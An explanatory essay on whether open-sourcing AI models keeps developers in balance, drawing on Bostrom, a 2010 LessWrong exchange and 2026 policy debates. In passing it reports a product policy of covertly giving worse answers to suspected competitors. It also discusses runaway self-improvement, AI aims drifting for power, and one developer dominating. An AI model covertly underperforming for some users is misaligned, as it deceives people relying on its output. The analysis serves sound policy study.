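# Does open-sourcing advanced AI keep its developers in balance?

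## What open release means and the four conditions for a balance

Open release means publishing some or all of what outsiders need to run, change or build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some developers publish a finished model and little else, some add the code and data behind it, and many publish research papers without a model. Supporters say, among other things, that open release makes products cheaper, speeds up research and limits concentration of power. If every developer can use what the leader has made, they argue, no single company, state or group should be able to pull far ahead and stay there. Critics answer that publication fails to keep developers level, or that it does so by creating a close race in which nobody can be careful without falling behind.

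### What a developer can release

Current AI models learn from examples. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is useful. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish the weights from the code and training data, and point out that many releases described as open contain only the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Full open source, as the Open Source Initiative defines it for AI, also requires releasing the code, data and methods so that others can rebuild the model and improve on it.

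| What the developer publishes | What a recipient can do | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the code to run them | Run the model on its own machines, study it, and modify it by further training | The means to build the model afresh |
| Training code | Reuse the procedure that produced the weights | The data, and the machines to train on |
| Training data | Rebuild the model, if it also has the code, or train a different one on the same material | The machines |
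| Methods and research findings | Write its own version and try to improve on the original | Working code, data, machines and the time to put them together |

Weights alone give a recipient considerable freedom. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, can change its behaviour at small cost. A user can remove the developer's safeguards this way, or weaken them by accident. The developer cannot take the weights back because, as Özcan and colleagues stress, anyone can keep copying them indefinitely. This permanence favours release as a way to keep developers in balance, since a follower keeps what it has downloaded even if the leader later becomes secretive. But the follower keeps only one fixed model. Without the training code and data, it cannot reproduce that model from scratch, and it may learn little about how to make the next one.

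In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) noted that besides code, science and data, a developer can also be open about its safety techniques, its systems' capabilities and its goals. These kinds of openness affect competition differently. For example, publishing a safety technique helps rivals with safety rather than giving them a faster route to a stronger model. Openness also comes in degrees. Bostrom illustrated the maximum with always-on webcams and microphones that would let outsiders follow research as it happened, and even the laboratories that published most freely at the time stopped well short of that.

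The definition of open release should also include timing. Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing code and ideas continuously and as promptly as practicable, unless he specifies otherwise. A developer that publishes a model only once it is using the successor in-house gives others something useful but keeps its lead. Even a developer that publishes promptly keeps some advantage, because others need time and effort to copy an idea and put it to use.

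### Why compute stays behind

Everything in the table is information, which costs almost nothing to copy. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models, is rival, because no other laboratory can use a chip during the hours that one laboratory is using it. A developer could publish the blueprints of its data centre, but readers would still have to buy the chips and find the power. It could also lend machines to its competitors, but it would then have fewer for itself, and it could ask for them back.

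Releasing weights passes on compute in one limited way, because whoever downloads them gets the result of an expensive training run for free. The recipient still needs its own compute to train a successor, and some even to run the downloaded model. The amount needed to run a model varies enormously, from a laptop for a small one to racks of specialised chips for the largest. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten text-generating models most downloaded in July 2025 from Hugging Face, a central repository for open models, some were about 400 times the size of others.

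Bostrom therefore expected that if everybody had the same algorithms, or even the same source code, developers would differ mainly in their compute and data. Developers could publish their data too, but often decline to for reasons of privacy or competition. More developers would then work near the state of the art. Influence would also depend more on existing wealth and political power, because money buys compute and governments can control it to some extent. A small team might discover a decisive algorithm, but it is much less likely to obtain most of the world's computing power. On this account, full openness would bring well-funded developers closer together but still leave a university department far behind them.

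### Three things called balance

People who say that openness keeps AI in balance may mean that users have equal access to it. A free model can help make access more equal if people have the hardware and skill to use it. But equal access does not require releasing a model. A company can provide it by selling everyone the same chatbot at the same price, while still holding the weights, setting the terms and keeping the ability to withdraw the service.

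They may mean instead that developers have an equal ability to build the next model. This takes compute and skilled staff as well as code and data, and sharing ideas matters most here. Bostrom gives a small mathematical model of this effect, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who pool their ideas has a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

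Suppose the lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each idea, which gives a group of ten a chance of about 9.6%. With one idea missing, the group is nine to ten times as likely to finish, roughly in proportion to its size. With three ideas missing, it is about 870 times as likely. Large groups therefore have an overwhelming advantage when development is closed, because each group must find many missing ideas for itself. When development is open and everyone is one insight short of the goal, a small group's chance is roughly proportional to its size.

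The remaining meaning is equal power to coerce or resist, which depends on whether any developer could use its AI to impose its will on the others and whether they could stop it. Equal ability to build AI doesn't guarantee this. On Bostrom's analysis, if plenty of hardware already exists and one last idea sets off explosive progress, openness makes it more likely that a small group finds that idea and takes control of the future. Conversely, a state that cannot build a frontier model, meaning the most capable AI at the time, might still use an older one to defend itself well enough that nobody can dictate to it.

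People easily confuse these meanings. Elon Musk, one of the founders of OpenAI, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small set of people could have "AI superpower". This argument moves from access to coercion, and it holds only if the AI that everyone has is good enough to hold off the AI that a few are building. The dispute over openness and the balance among developers concerns the ability to build and the power to coerce. In that dispute, parity means that no developer is far enough ahead to dominate the others.

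### The exchange on LessWrong

An early and unusually exact version of the dispute took place in December 2010 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the future of AI. The thread, *Best career models for doing research?*, opened with a question about whether to do research inside a university or independently, and some of the discussion turned to AI. After a warning that shared source code would let the hastiest party launch a powerful AI first, one commenter answered that openness in fact makes it less likely that any party will draw massively ahead, and called it "an equalising force". A reply came back that this holds only under four conditions, each with a probability attached:

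- There is no point at which AI "fooms", forum slang for sudden runaway self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and the progress feeds on itself (0.4). Should a runaway occur, a lead of weeks might grow beyond reach before anyone had copied anything.
- Somebody enforces sharing well enough that no bad organisation can take the common code, add refinements in secret and keep the advantage (0.2).
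- Competing AIs form a stable equilibrium of power at every stage of their advance (0.05). Equal strength alone would not ensure this, since two equal rivals may each stand to gain by striking first.
- No developer can trade goal stability for optimising power (0.5). Goal stability is the degree to which an AI keeps the same aims as people modify, retrain or improve it; optimising power is, roughly, its ability to bring about whatever it aims at. If the trade is possible, a developer willing to let its AI's aims drift could outrun a more careful one that started from identical code.

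The critic gave the condition about coercion by far the lowest probability. The critic rated successful enforcement of sharing four times as likely as evenly matched AIs staying in balance.

### What the estimates amount to

The reply did not include the product of the four probabilities. If the conditions are independent, meaning that whether one holds does not change the probability of the others, the probability that all four hold is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.002, or one in 500.

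Independence is hard to believe here. A runaway by one AI would itself upset any equilibrium among competitors, so an equilibrium at every stage more or less presupposes that no runaway happens. In that case the 0.05 already allows for the risk of a runaway, and multiplying by 0.4 counts the same obstacle twice. Without the double counting the answer is 0.005. Enforced sharing also removes one way of breaking an equilibrium, and so does the absence of any gain from loosened goals. Worlds where the equilibrium lasts are therefore probably worlds where these two conditions hold more often than usual. If sharing held in 60% of such worlds, and the condition on goals in 80% of those, the result would be 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.024, twelve times the simple product. (Those two percentages are invented, to show how much turns on them.)

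On the critic's estimates, the chance that all four conditions hold could be anywhere from zero to 0.05. It cannot exceed the chance of the least likely condition, and it would be zero if some conditions ruled out others. There is some reason to fear that they do. An authority strong enough to make every developer publish its work might have to be stronger than all of them, and its dominance would then have replaced the balance among rivals. The figure of 0.002 would be correct if each estimate were conditional on the earlier conditions holding (the chance of enforced sharing given no runaway, for example), but nothing in the comment indicates that reading.

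Even one in 20 would count against the claim that open release guarantees a balance. The commenter who called open release an equalising force claimed only that it lowers the chance of one party getting far ahead. This is a comparison between a world with more openness and a world with less, and it can be true even if the balance is fragile in both.

This made-up example uses the critic's 0.4 for the chance that no runaway occurs and sets the other three conditions aside. Suppose that without a runaway, one developer comes to dominate with probability 0.5 if everyone works in secret and 0.3 if much of the work is open. With a runaway, the probability is 0.9 either way. The overall chance of domination is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 under secrecy, and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66 under openness. Openness lowers the chance by eight percentage points, but the balance still fails about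 two times in three.

The rest of the exchange fits this reading. The defender of open source assumed that machine intelligence would speed up its own creation, and fully expected some organisations to keep their code secret. The critic put the chance of such secrecy at 0.8, which the defender considered far too low. The defender was therefore more pessimistic than the critic about enforcement, but still thought an even balance was more likely with open source than without it.

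The weaker claim, that openness lowers the chance of domination, does not make openness good on the whole, because a closer race may raise other dangers. It also makes the size of each effect important, and the four conditions don't measure size because they are worded in absolute terms ("no point", "at all points"). Each condition is better treated as a matter of degree. A secret refinement worth two weeks breaches the sharing condition far less than one worth two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, a lead that could be harmless if AI improves slowly and decisive if it improves fast.

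## The case that open release keeps developers level

Supporters of open release give several largely separate reasons why it should narrow the gaps between developers, though some are stronger than others. Rivals can copy a published advance. Newcomers can start from a free model instead of paying to train one. Users can take their copy elsewhere if a supplier treats them badly. And when many organisations supply AI, no single one can cut off everyone's access.

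### Copying an advance

A developer that finds a better way to train models keeps its advantage until its rivals have the method too. They can rediscover it or read about it, and reading is usually faster. Suppose rivals would need ten months to rediscover a method but only two to put a published one to use. Publication then cuts the inventor's advantage from ten months to two. The LessWrong commenter who called openness an equalising force in 2010 feared that a disreputable organisation would use machine intelligence to get ahead and stay ahead.

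Copying can help other developers keep up even if the leader publishes nothing. If another developer releases the weights of a model six months behind the frontier, everyone with the machines to run it is at most six months behind in the AI they can use. Without that release, many of them would have only what closed companies agreed to sell them. The best open model therefore sets a minimum level of AI available to them, which rises with each stronger release. A closed leader can read what the others publish without publishing anything itself, but it will already know much of it, so publication probably helps the followers more.

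A closed developer also loses some of its advantage through its products, because rivals can train their own models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he granted that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though he does not think it can make them equal. If the company that distills a rival's model then publishes the weights of its own, everyone else benefits too.

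### Entering the market

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski estimates that the full cost of training a new frontier model is in the billions of dollars. A company that starts from an open model avoids most of that expense and can compete with much larger firms.

This makes it cheaper to enter a business that uses models, but it may not make it easier to enter the business of building them, and some evidence suggests it makes it harder. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told his board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as the company's GPT-3 and small enough to run on consumer hardware. He expected such a release to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and to make it harder for new efforts to find funding. Willison (2026), a software developer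 who follows the industry, reproduces the email, which became public through a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman.

Investors have little reason to fund a model when the public can already download one as good. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, so the email is evidence of what Altman expected, not of whether he was right. But it does suggest that a free model can protect its maker from competition at that level of ability. Developers aiming well above the free model escape this effect, and they also need the most money.

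Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that the history of open-source software is a poor guide to open models. Volunteers can write software with little more than their own time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, asks who will pay for training if the models are free. The argument that open release helps new companies enter the market is therefore sound for those that build on existing models but doubtful for those that might catch the leader.

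### Leaving a bad supplier

An open-source licence lets anyone copy a program's code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. In the 2010 exchange, the commenter defending openness argued that forking protects against abuse, because if the people running an open project behave unethically, others can take the code and make an ethical version. Users of secret software have to accept whatever its owner gives them. The commenter also said that many of the worst abuses in the software industry seemed to have come from companies that kept their code closed.

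The critic replied that this reversed cause and effect. Open projects are less abusive, the critic argued, because organisations that would abuse their users do not open their software. On this view, openness is a sign of good behaviour but does little to produce it, so requiring a bad organisation to open its code would not make it better.

The commenter answered that an owner who exploits customers will lose them, whatever the owner's character, if they can easily move to a fork, a version developed from a copy of the code. The example was LibreOffice, then a few months old. Oracle had acquired OpenOffice, a free set of office programs, when it bought the company behind it. Some of the developers feared that Oracle would exploit the users, so they copied the code and continued developing it as LibreOffice.

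This example is stronger than the commenter made it sound, because Oracle bought software that was already open rather than choosing to open it. The claim that only trustworthy organisations open their code therefore doesn't explain away the developers' distrust of Oracle, and the licence protected users after control passed to an owner they did not trust. The critic's point still weakens the general appeal to experience, because a comparison of open and closed vendors can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of the kind of company that chooses it, and both may matter.

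Forking an AI model is harder than forking conventional software. The LibreOffice developers had the complete source code and needed mainly their own labour to continue. Users who have only a model's weights would have to pay for a new training run to get a successor. Forking therefore protects users from a price rise or a change of terms only for as long as the old model remains useful. The possibility of customers leaving may also restrain a supplier before any do. None of this restrains a developer that never releases anything. The critic made this objection too, saying that a fork gives people good software of their own but does not stop somebody else's harmful AI.

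### Single points of control

A supplier that holds the weights can also withdraw a model, or a government can force it to. This happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after the company launched the first of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Anthropic had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

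The Chinese company Zhipu AI released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models. Users who had downloaded an open model kept it throughout. Other closed models also remained available, and Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the ability that had worried the government. So competition among closed suppliers can also prevent one company's shutdown from leaving everyone without AI. But if those suppliers all answer to the same government, that government can shut them all down, whereas it would struggle to recall copies of an open model from machines around the world.

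Developers who control access to their models can influence who builds the next model as well as who uses the current one. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy under which its product could give worse answers, without notice, to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to set it. He sees a "permissioned frontier" forming, where scientists can do the most advanced work only if they join one of a few secretive companies or get its consent.

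In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez, two other computer scientists outside the leading companies, make a related argument about knowledge. If nearly everyone who understands the strongest systems works for the companies that make them, regulators have to take advice from the firms they regulate. Asawa and Gonzalez consider this worse than the situation with nuclear weapons, where governments kept the designs secret but enough independent scientists understood the underlying physics to warn the public and challenge official policy.

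These researchers regard concentrated control as a danger in itself, even in the hands of well-meaning people, but they don't conclude that developers should release everything. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a well-funded research commons, which he accepts would still have less money than the largest companies. Asawa and Gonzalez doubt that private investors will fund enough open frontier models, and they expect governments to resist the release of any that are dangerous. Weaker open models, they argue, would avoid the safety problem but leave power just as concentrated, which is a serious limit on the case for open release.

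### From OpenAI to Meta

The idea that wide distribution protects against domination helped shape OpenAI. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That December, OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit and said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI did not promise to release every model, and it aimed to spread AI among individuals as much as to keep developers level.

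Musk later said that OpenAI had been an open-source non-profit meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google" (Fortune, 2023). The aim of balancing a single rival can conflict with the aim of wide distribution, which would require OpenAI to give away some of what made it strong. A counterweight has to be strong, but it could keep everything secret. OpenAI did later become much less open, as did Meta for a time.

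Meta made the most prominent corporate case in 2024, when it was releasing the weights of its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He was frank about Meta's own interest, explaining that its business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue as it would a closed competitor's (Hugging Face, *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*).

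In August 2026 Zuckerberg made the argument more broadly in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation than the other.

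The example depends on the lawyers being about equally good. Zuckerberg proposes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, so a rich litigant could presumably still buy more help than a poor one. Most people would also use a service that Meta runs. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026), Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important but objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. Lane wanted as much competition as possible, which is closer to parity among developers than universal access to one company's AI.

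### The statement of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington began to talk about cracking down on Chinese AI. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement urging US policymakers to support open-weight models.

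Much of the signatories' case concerns customers. They argue that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights create competition among model developers and in the markets for chips, cloud services and applications, and that this competition spreads the gains from AI. In their view, relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a few providers.

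The signatories come closest to addressing parity when they ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions. They recommend frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and cheaper specialised ones elsewhere, and they do not claim that open models match the frontier. They also ask for wider access to compute for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and tools. Those requests would make little sense if a newcomer could compete with the leaders just by downloading weights.

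The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or undo. They reply that closed models can also fail or be breached, that outside researchers can find flaws in open ones, and that defenders need tools comparable to those of attackers. On distillation, they ask policymakers to distinguish between ordinary learning from a model's outputs and unlawful extraction, but they don't say where the line falls.

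Press reports give different numbers of signatories because organisations kept joining. Nvidia's copy from the day of publication lists 25, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported the same number that day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32, including OpenAI. Google and SpaceX had joined by Monday 27 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave a total of 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft put it at more than 270 as of 3 August, ten days after publication.

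Anthropic was the best-known company that did not sign. In his post of 27 July, Amodei denied that it had ever sought a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted part of the economic argument, agreeing that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He objected mainly on safety, disputing that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

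### Who gains from cheap models

Many signatories stand to profit if the policy succeeds. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that cheap models can increase demand for Nvidia's chips, because people need chips to run them. They can also increase demand for the machines that cloud companies rent out. Application companies save money by using a free model instead of paying for a closed one. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models. Artzi says academics, including himself, also stand to benefit because they depend on open models for their research. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed.

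Closed developers have interests as well, since cheap open models threaten the revenue they need to recover their training costs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that both companies could gain from greater scrutiny of open weights. It also reported the charge by David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that large firms could use such scrutiny to shut out competitors. Axios published this two days before the statement, which OpenAI had signed by the end of that week. Such a quick change of position is hard to attribute to long reflection on the balance of power.

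Such facts are a good reason to doubt what a company says about its motives, but they don't affect whether copying narrows a lead or whether users can leave a bad supplier. The public gets the same file whether a company publishes weights to damage a competitor or out of principle. Nvidia may want more buyers for its chips, and open models may create them by making AI easier for other firms to use, which is the same effect the public argument relies on.

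A company's motive helps predict what it will release and for how long. Meta's reason for giving models away in 2024 applied only while it was not selling access to them. Altman's plan was to release a model strong enough to discourage competitors, at a level OpenAI had reached two years earlier. Artzi suggests that Nvidia benefits when AI work is spread across many companies that are each too weak to design their own chips. If so, open release could make model developers more evenly matched while leaving them all dependent on the same chip supplier.

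## The case that open release fails to level them or makes a close race worse

People who doubt that open release keeps developers in balance often conflate two objections. The secrecy objection is that release doesn't level developers, because a closed developer can take everything the others publish, add private improvements and stay ahead. The haste objection is that release levels them too well, removing the lead that a careful developer could have used to work on safety, so the hastiest of many holders of the technology decides when to launch. Both came up within a few comments of each other in the 2010 LessWrong thread. They conflict because the secrecy objection assumes that a lead survives publication, while the haste objection assumes that it doesn't.

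### What a closed developer keeps

If an open developer and a closed one are equally able, the open one can't draw level by publishing more. Doing so may even put the closed one further ahead by saving it from having to rediscover the published results.

OpenAI's founders accepted from the start that others could build on its work without sharing the results. When they announced the organisation, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that its work would be available to everyone, and added, "If you take it and repurpose it you don't have to share that." Scott Alexander quoted the interview in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), his Slate Star Codex essay against the plan.

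Much of what developers know seems to be private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares how much compute different developers need to reach the same capability. Shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while techniques specific to one developer produced differences in efficiency of up to 61 times. The 61-fold difference is an extreme, so it is a poor guide to the gap between two typical leaders, but it would be hard to explain if all developers used the same techniques.

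A rich developer can stay ahead even if every developer has the same methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on training compute and *f* describes how well the field turns that money into performance. Cheaper chips and better algorithms improve *f* over time. This has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. It also has a performance effect, because the same budget buys a better model. If all developers share *f*, the one with the largest *i* still reaches each new capability first, and has usually advanced further by the time smaller developers reach it.

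Pilz and colleagues say that followers can catch up when performance beyond some level is no longer useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much by doing better. But where rivals compete directly, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slight edge can win most of the reward. A contest for power among developers looks more like this kind of direct competition.

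The secrecy objection is weaker for weights than for methods, because anyone who gets the weights also gets the benefit of a large *i*. But this helps followers catch the leader only if the leader releases its own weights.

### The hastiest holder

Alexander's essay opens with a parable in which some scientists in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts, and they post the instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

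He then imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight". The hope was that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and build up a lead, making the fight unfair. But if Dr. Good publishes, Dr. Amoral can start from the same place and launch while Dr. Good is still testing.

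The danger grows with the number of holders. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder independently has a 2% chance of launching without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 2% with one holder, about 18% with ten, and about 64% with fifty.

In a paper on openness published in 2017, Bostrom explains more exactly what the careful developer loses. He is concerned with the control problem of how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. Part of the solution may depend on details of the finished system, in which case nobody can complete it in advance. If that part takes six months once everything else works, a developer with a year's lead can finish it and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to choose between finishing it and staying in front.

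Making an AI safe may also reduce its performance. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that accepts such a handicap may lose the lead. A developer well ahead could accept it for a while and use the time to find a better method, or to get other developers to agree not to launch the faster and more dangerous kind.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes a plan in which the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on preventing its AI from pursuing unintended goals. If open release cut a nine-month lead to two months, the company would lose most of its time for that work.

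Anthropic has given up a commitment to pause for much the reason Bostrom describes. Its safety policy used to require it to halt development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

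This is good evidence that close competition makes it harder to pause, but much weaker evidence against open release, because Anthropic's closest rivals also keep their best models closed. Competition can become close without anyone publishing anything. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay critical of the organisation's founding strategy, describes two separate harms. OpenAI made a race more likely by becoming a credible competitor to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and would have done so even if it had kept its results secret. Sharing those results then made it easier for further competitors to appear, some of which might care less about safety.

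### When both objections apply

The two objections can't both apply in full to the same release. If private improvements keep the leader a year ahead whatever others publish, the leader has a year to work on safety. But if publication brings all developers within a week of one another, none of them has the lasting advantage described in the secrecy objection.

Open release can both fail to level developers and make a close race worse when only some of them publish. Suppose the careful developers publish and the careless ones don't. The careless ones then have everything the careful ones have found, plus some private improvements, so the careful developers lose their lead and the careless ones pull ahead. This may be the most worrying case, and it requires only that the careful developers be the more open ones. It is unclear whether they are, since a developer worried about safety may also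 be the most reluctant to publish.

A lead can also be long enough for a developer to dominate its rivals but too short for it to finish the necessary safety work before they catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety work takes six months and that a three-month lead is enough to dominate everyone else. A developer one month ahead could do neither, and a developer twelve months ahead could do either. A developer four months ahead could dominate but could not finish the safety work in time. If domination took a nine-month lead instead, a developer seven months ahead would have time for the safety work without being able to dominate the others.

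Finally, some dangers depend on what an AI can do rather than on who is ahead. In the model that Pilz and colleagues use, the largest developer reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. The leader stays ahead throughout, but the hastiest of those with the capability still determines when it is misused. This happens later than the leader could have misused it, and the leader may be able to use the delay to build defences with its stronger model. In some fields, however, such as biotechnology, a better model may not be enough to stop an attack.

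The secrecy objection is therefore most convincing when progress takes many expensive steps that a developer can keep secret. The haste objection is most convincing when developers need only one more idea, that idea is published and cheap to use, and making the result safe takes much longer than making it work.

### Who pays for the next model

Both objections assume that somebody keeps paying to advance the frontier. Bostrom asks whether openness would weaken the incentive to do so. He starts from an argument, associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that a firm earns less from its ideas if it can't keep others from using them. On this argument, requiring openness spreads existing technology faster but may slow the development of new technology.

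Bostrom gives several reasons why firms would still invest in research. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator gets a short monopoly. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable, like a mining company that publishes a new extraction technique and then uses it on its own ore. Doing research keeps a firm's staff able to understand research done elsewhere. The best young researchers also want to publish to build their reputations, so a secretive employer may struggle to hire them.

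He concludes that a general rule requiring openness could either speed up or slow down progress, while one laboratory's voluntary decision to be more open would probably speed it up. Even the effect of a voluntary decision is uncertain, and he cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, giving away innovations displaces so much private research that growth falls.

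Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made the same argument in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. In a post quoted by cloudmagazin (2026), he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow the advance of the frontier by discouraging investment in it. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that Linux, a free operating system, reproduced many functions of Windows and macOS and became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing. He argues that free substitutes pose little threat to the best model if customers will pay for it, and that if they won't, they have judged the premium not worth paying.

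Stout's reply leaves out how long the premium lasts. Customers may pay more for the best model, but its developer may still not recover the cost if a free one catches up within months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives this some support. In its economic model, when the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrows as it did in the paper's data, the share of the market going to alternatives outside the paid models rises from 0.19 to 0.39. The difference between what a proprietary model is worth to society and what its owner earns also widens. That would weaken the incentive to build one, but the calculation doesn't establish that anyone has cut spending.

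If Ball is right, open release narrows the gap between developers partly by slowing the leader, which also gives everyone more time to work on safety and so counts against the haste objection. Bostrom worried that openness might instead speed up AI in general, leaving less time to prepare, and that safety research would gain less from extra openness because most of it is already public. He expected either change in speed to be modest and gave more weight to how close the race would be.

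### Monopoly and its alternatives

Bostrom grants the main claim for open release, which is that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and more likely that many people's preferences shape the future.

How much that is worth depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom suggests in his notes that a close race may look attractive to someone who gives priority to people alive today. A civilisation with advanced AI might be so rich that a person would gain far more by going from nothing to a small share than from a small share to a large one, and spreading power improves the odds of getting something. For someone who gives equal weight to future generations, humanity's chance of survival matters more. From that point of view, Bostrom judges the political effects of openness negative overall, even before counting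 the damage to safety work.

Bostrom's reason is that openness also makes a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the top, able to solve the major global coordination problems. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. Bostrom fears that without one, the world's safety would depend on no future technology strongly favouring attack over defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a devastating microbe and nobody could afford to guard against it, somebody would probably release it, and the risk would grow with the number of independent powers.

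The leader in a closed race has no obligation to build a benign singleton, which weakens this argument. Bostrom's case for preserving a lead assumes a fair chance that the leader will be responsible, or at least willing to negotiate. A reader who thinks that unlikely will put more weight on what he concedes about monopoly.

He also doubts that a large number of AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who use the same published code are likely to build similar systems, which could all have the same flaw. Openness may therefore increase the number of AIs but also make them more alike, so its overall effect on their diversity is unclear.

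### Openness about safety and goals

Most of Bostrom's worries concern code and scientific ideas. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers can more easily deceive themselves about an AI's safety than about its abilities, which they test constantly, so outside critics may improve safety more than performance. Outsiders might dilute the efforts of an unusually conscientious group, though Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are unusually conscientious.

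Openness about goals can weaken the race. A developer that expects to benefit even if a rival wins has less reason to cut corners, and Bostrom suggests that developers could create that expectation by holding shares in one another, doing joint research and pledging to collaborate. A believable commitment to share advanced AI would have a similar effect. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but in at least one formal model, developers who know how close their rivals are take more risks.

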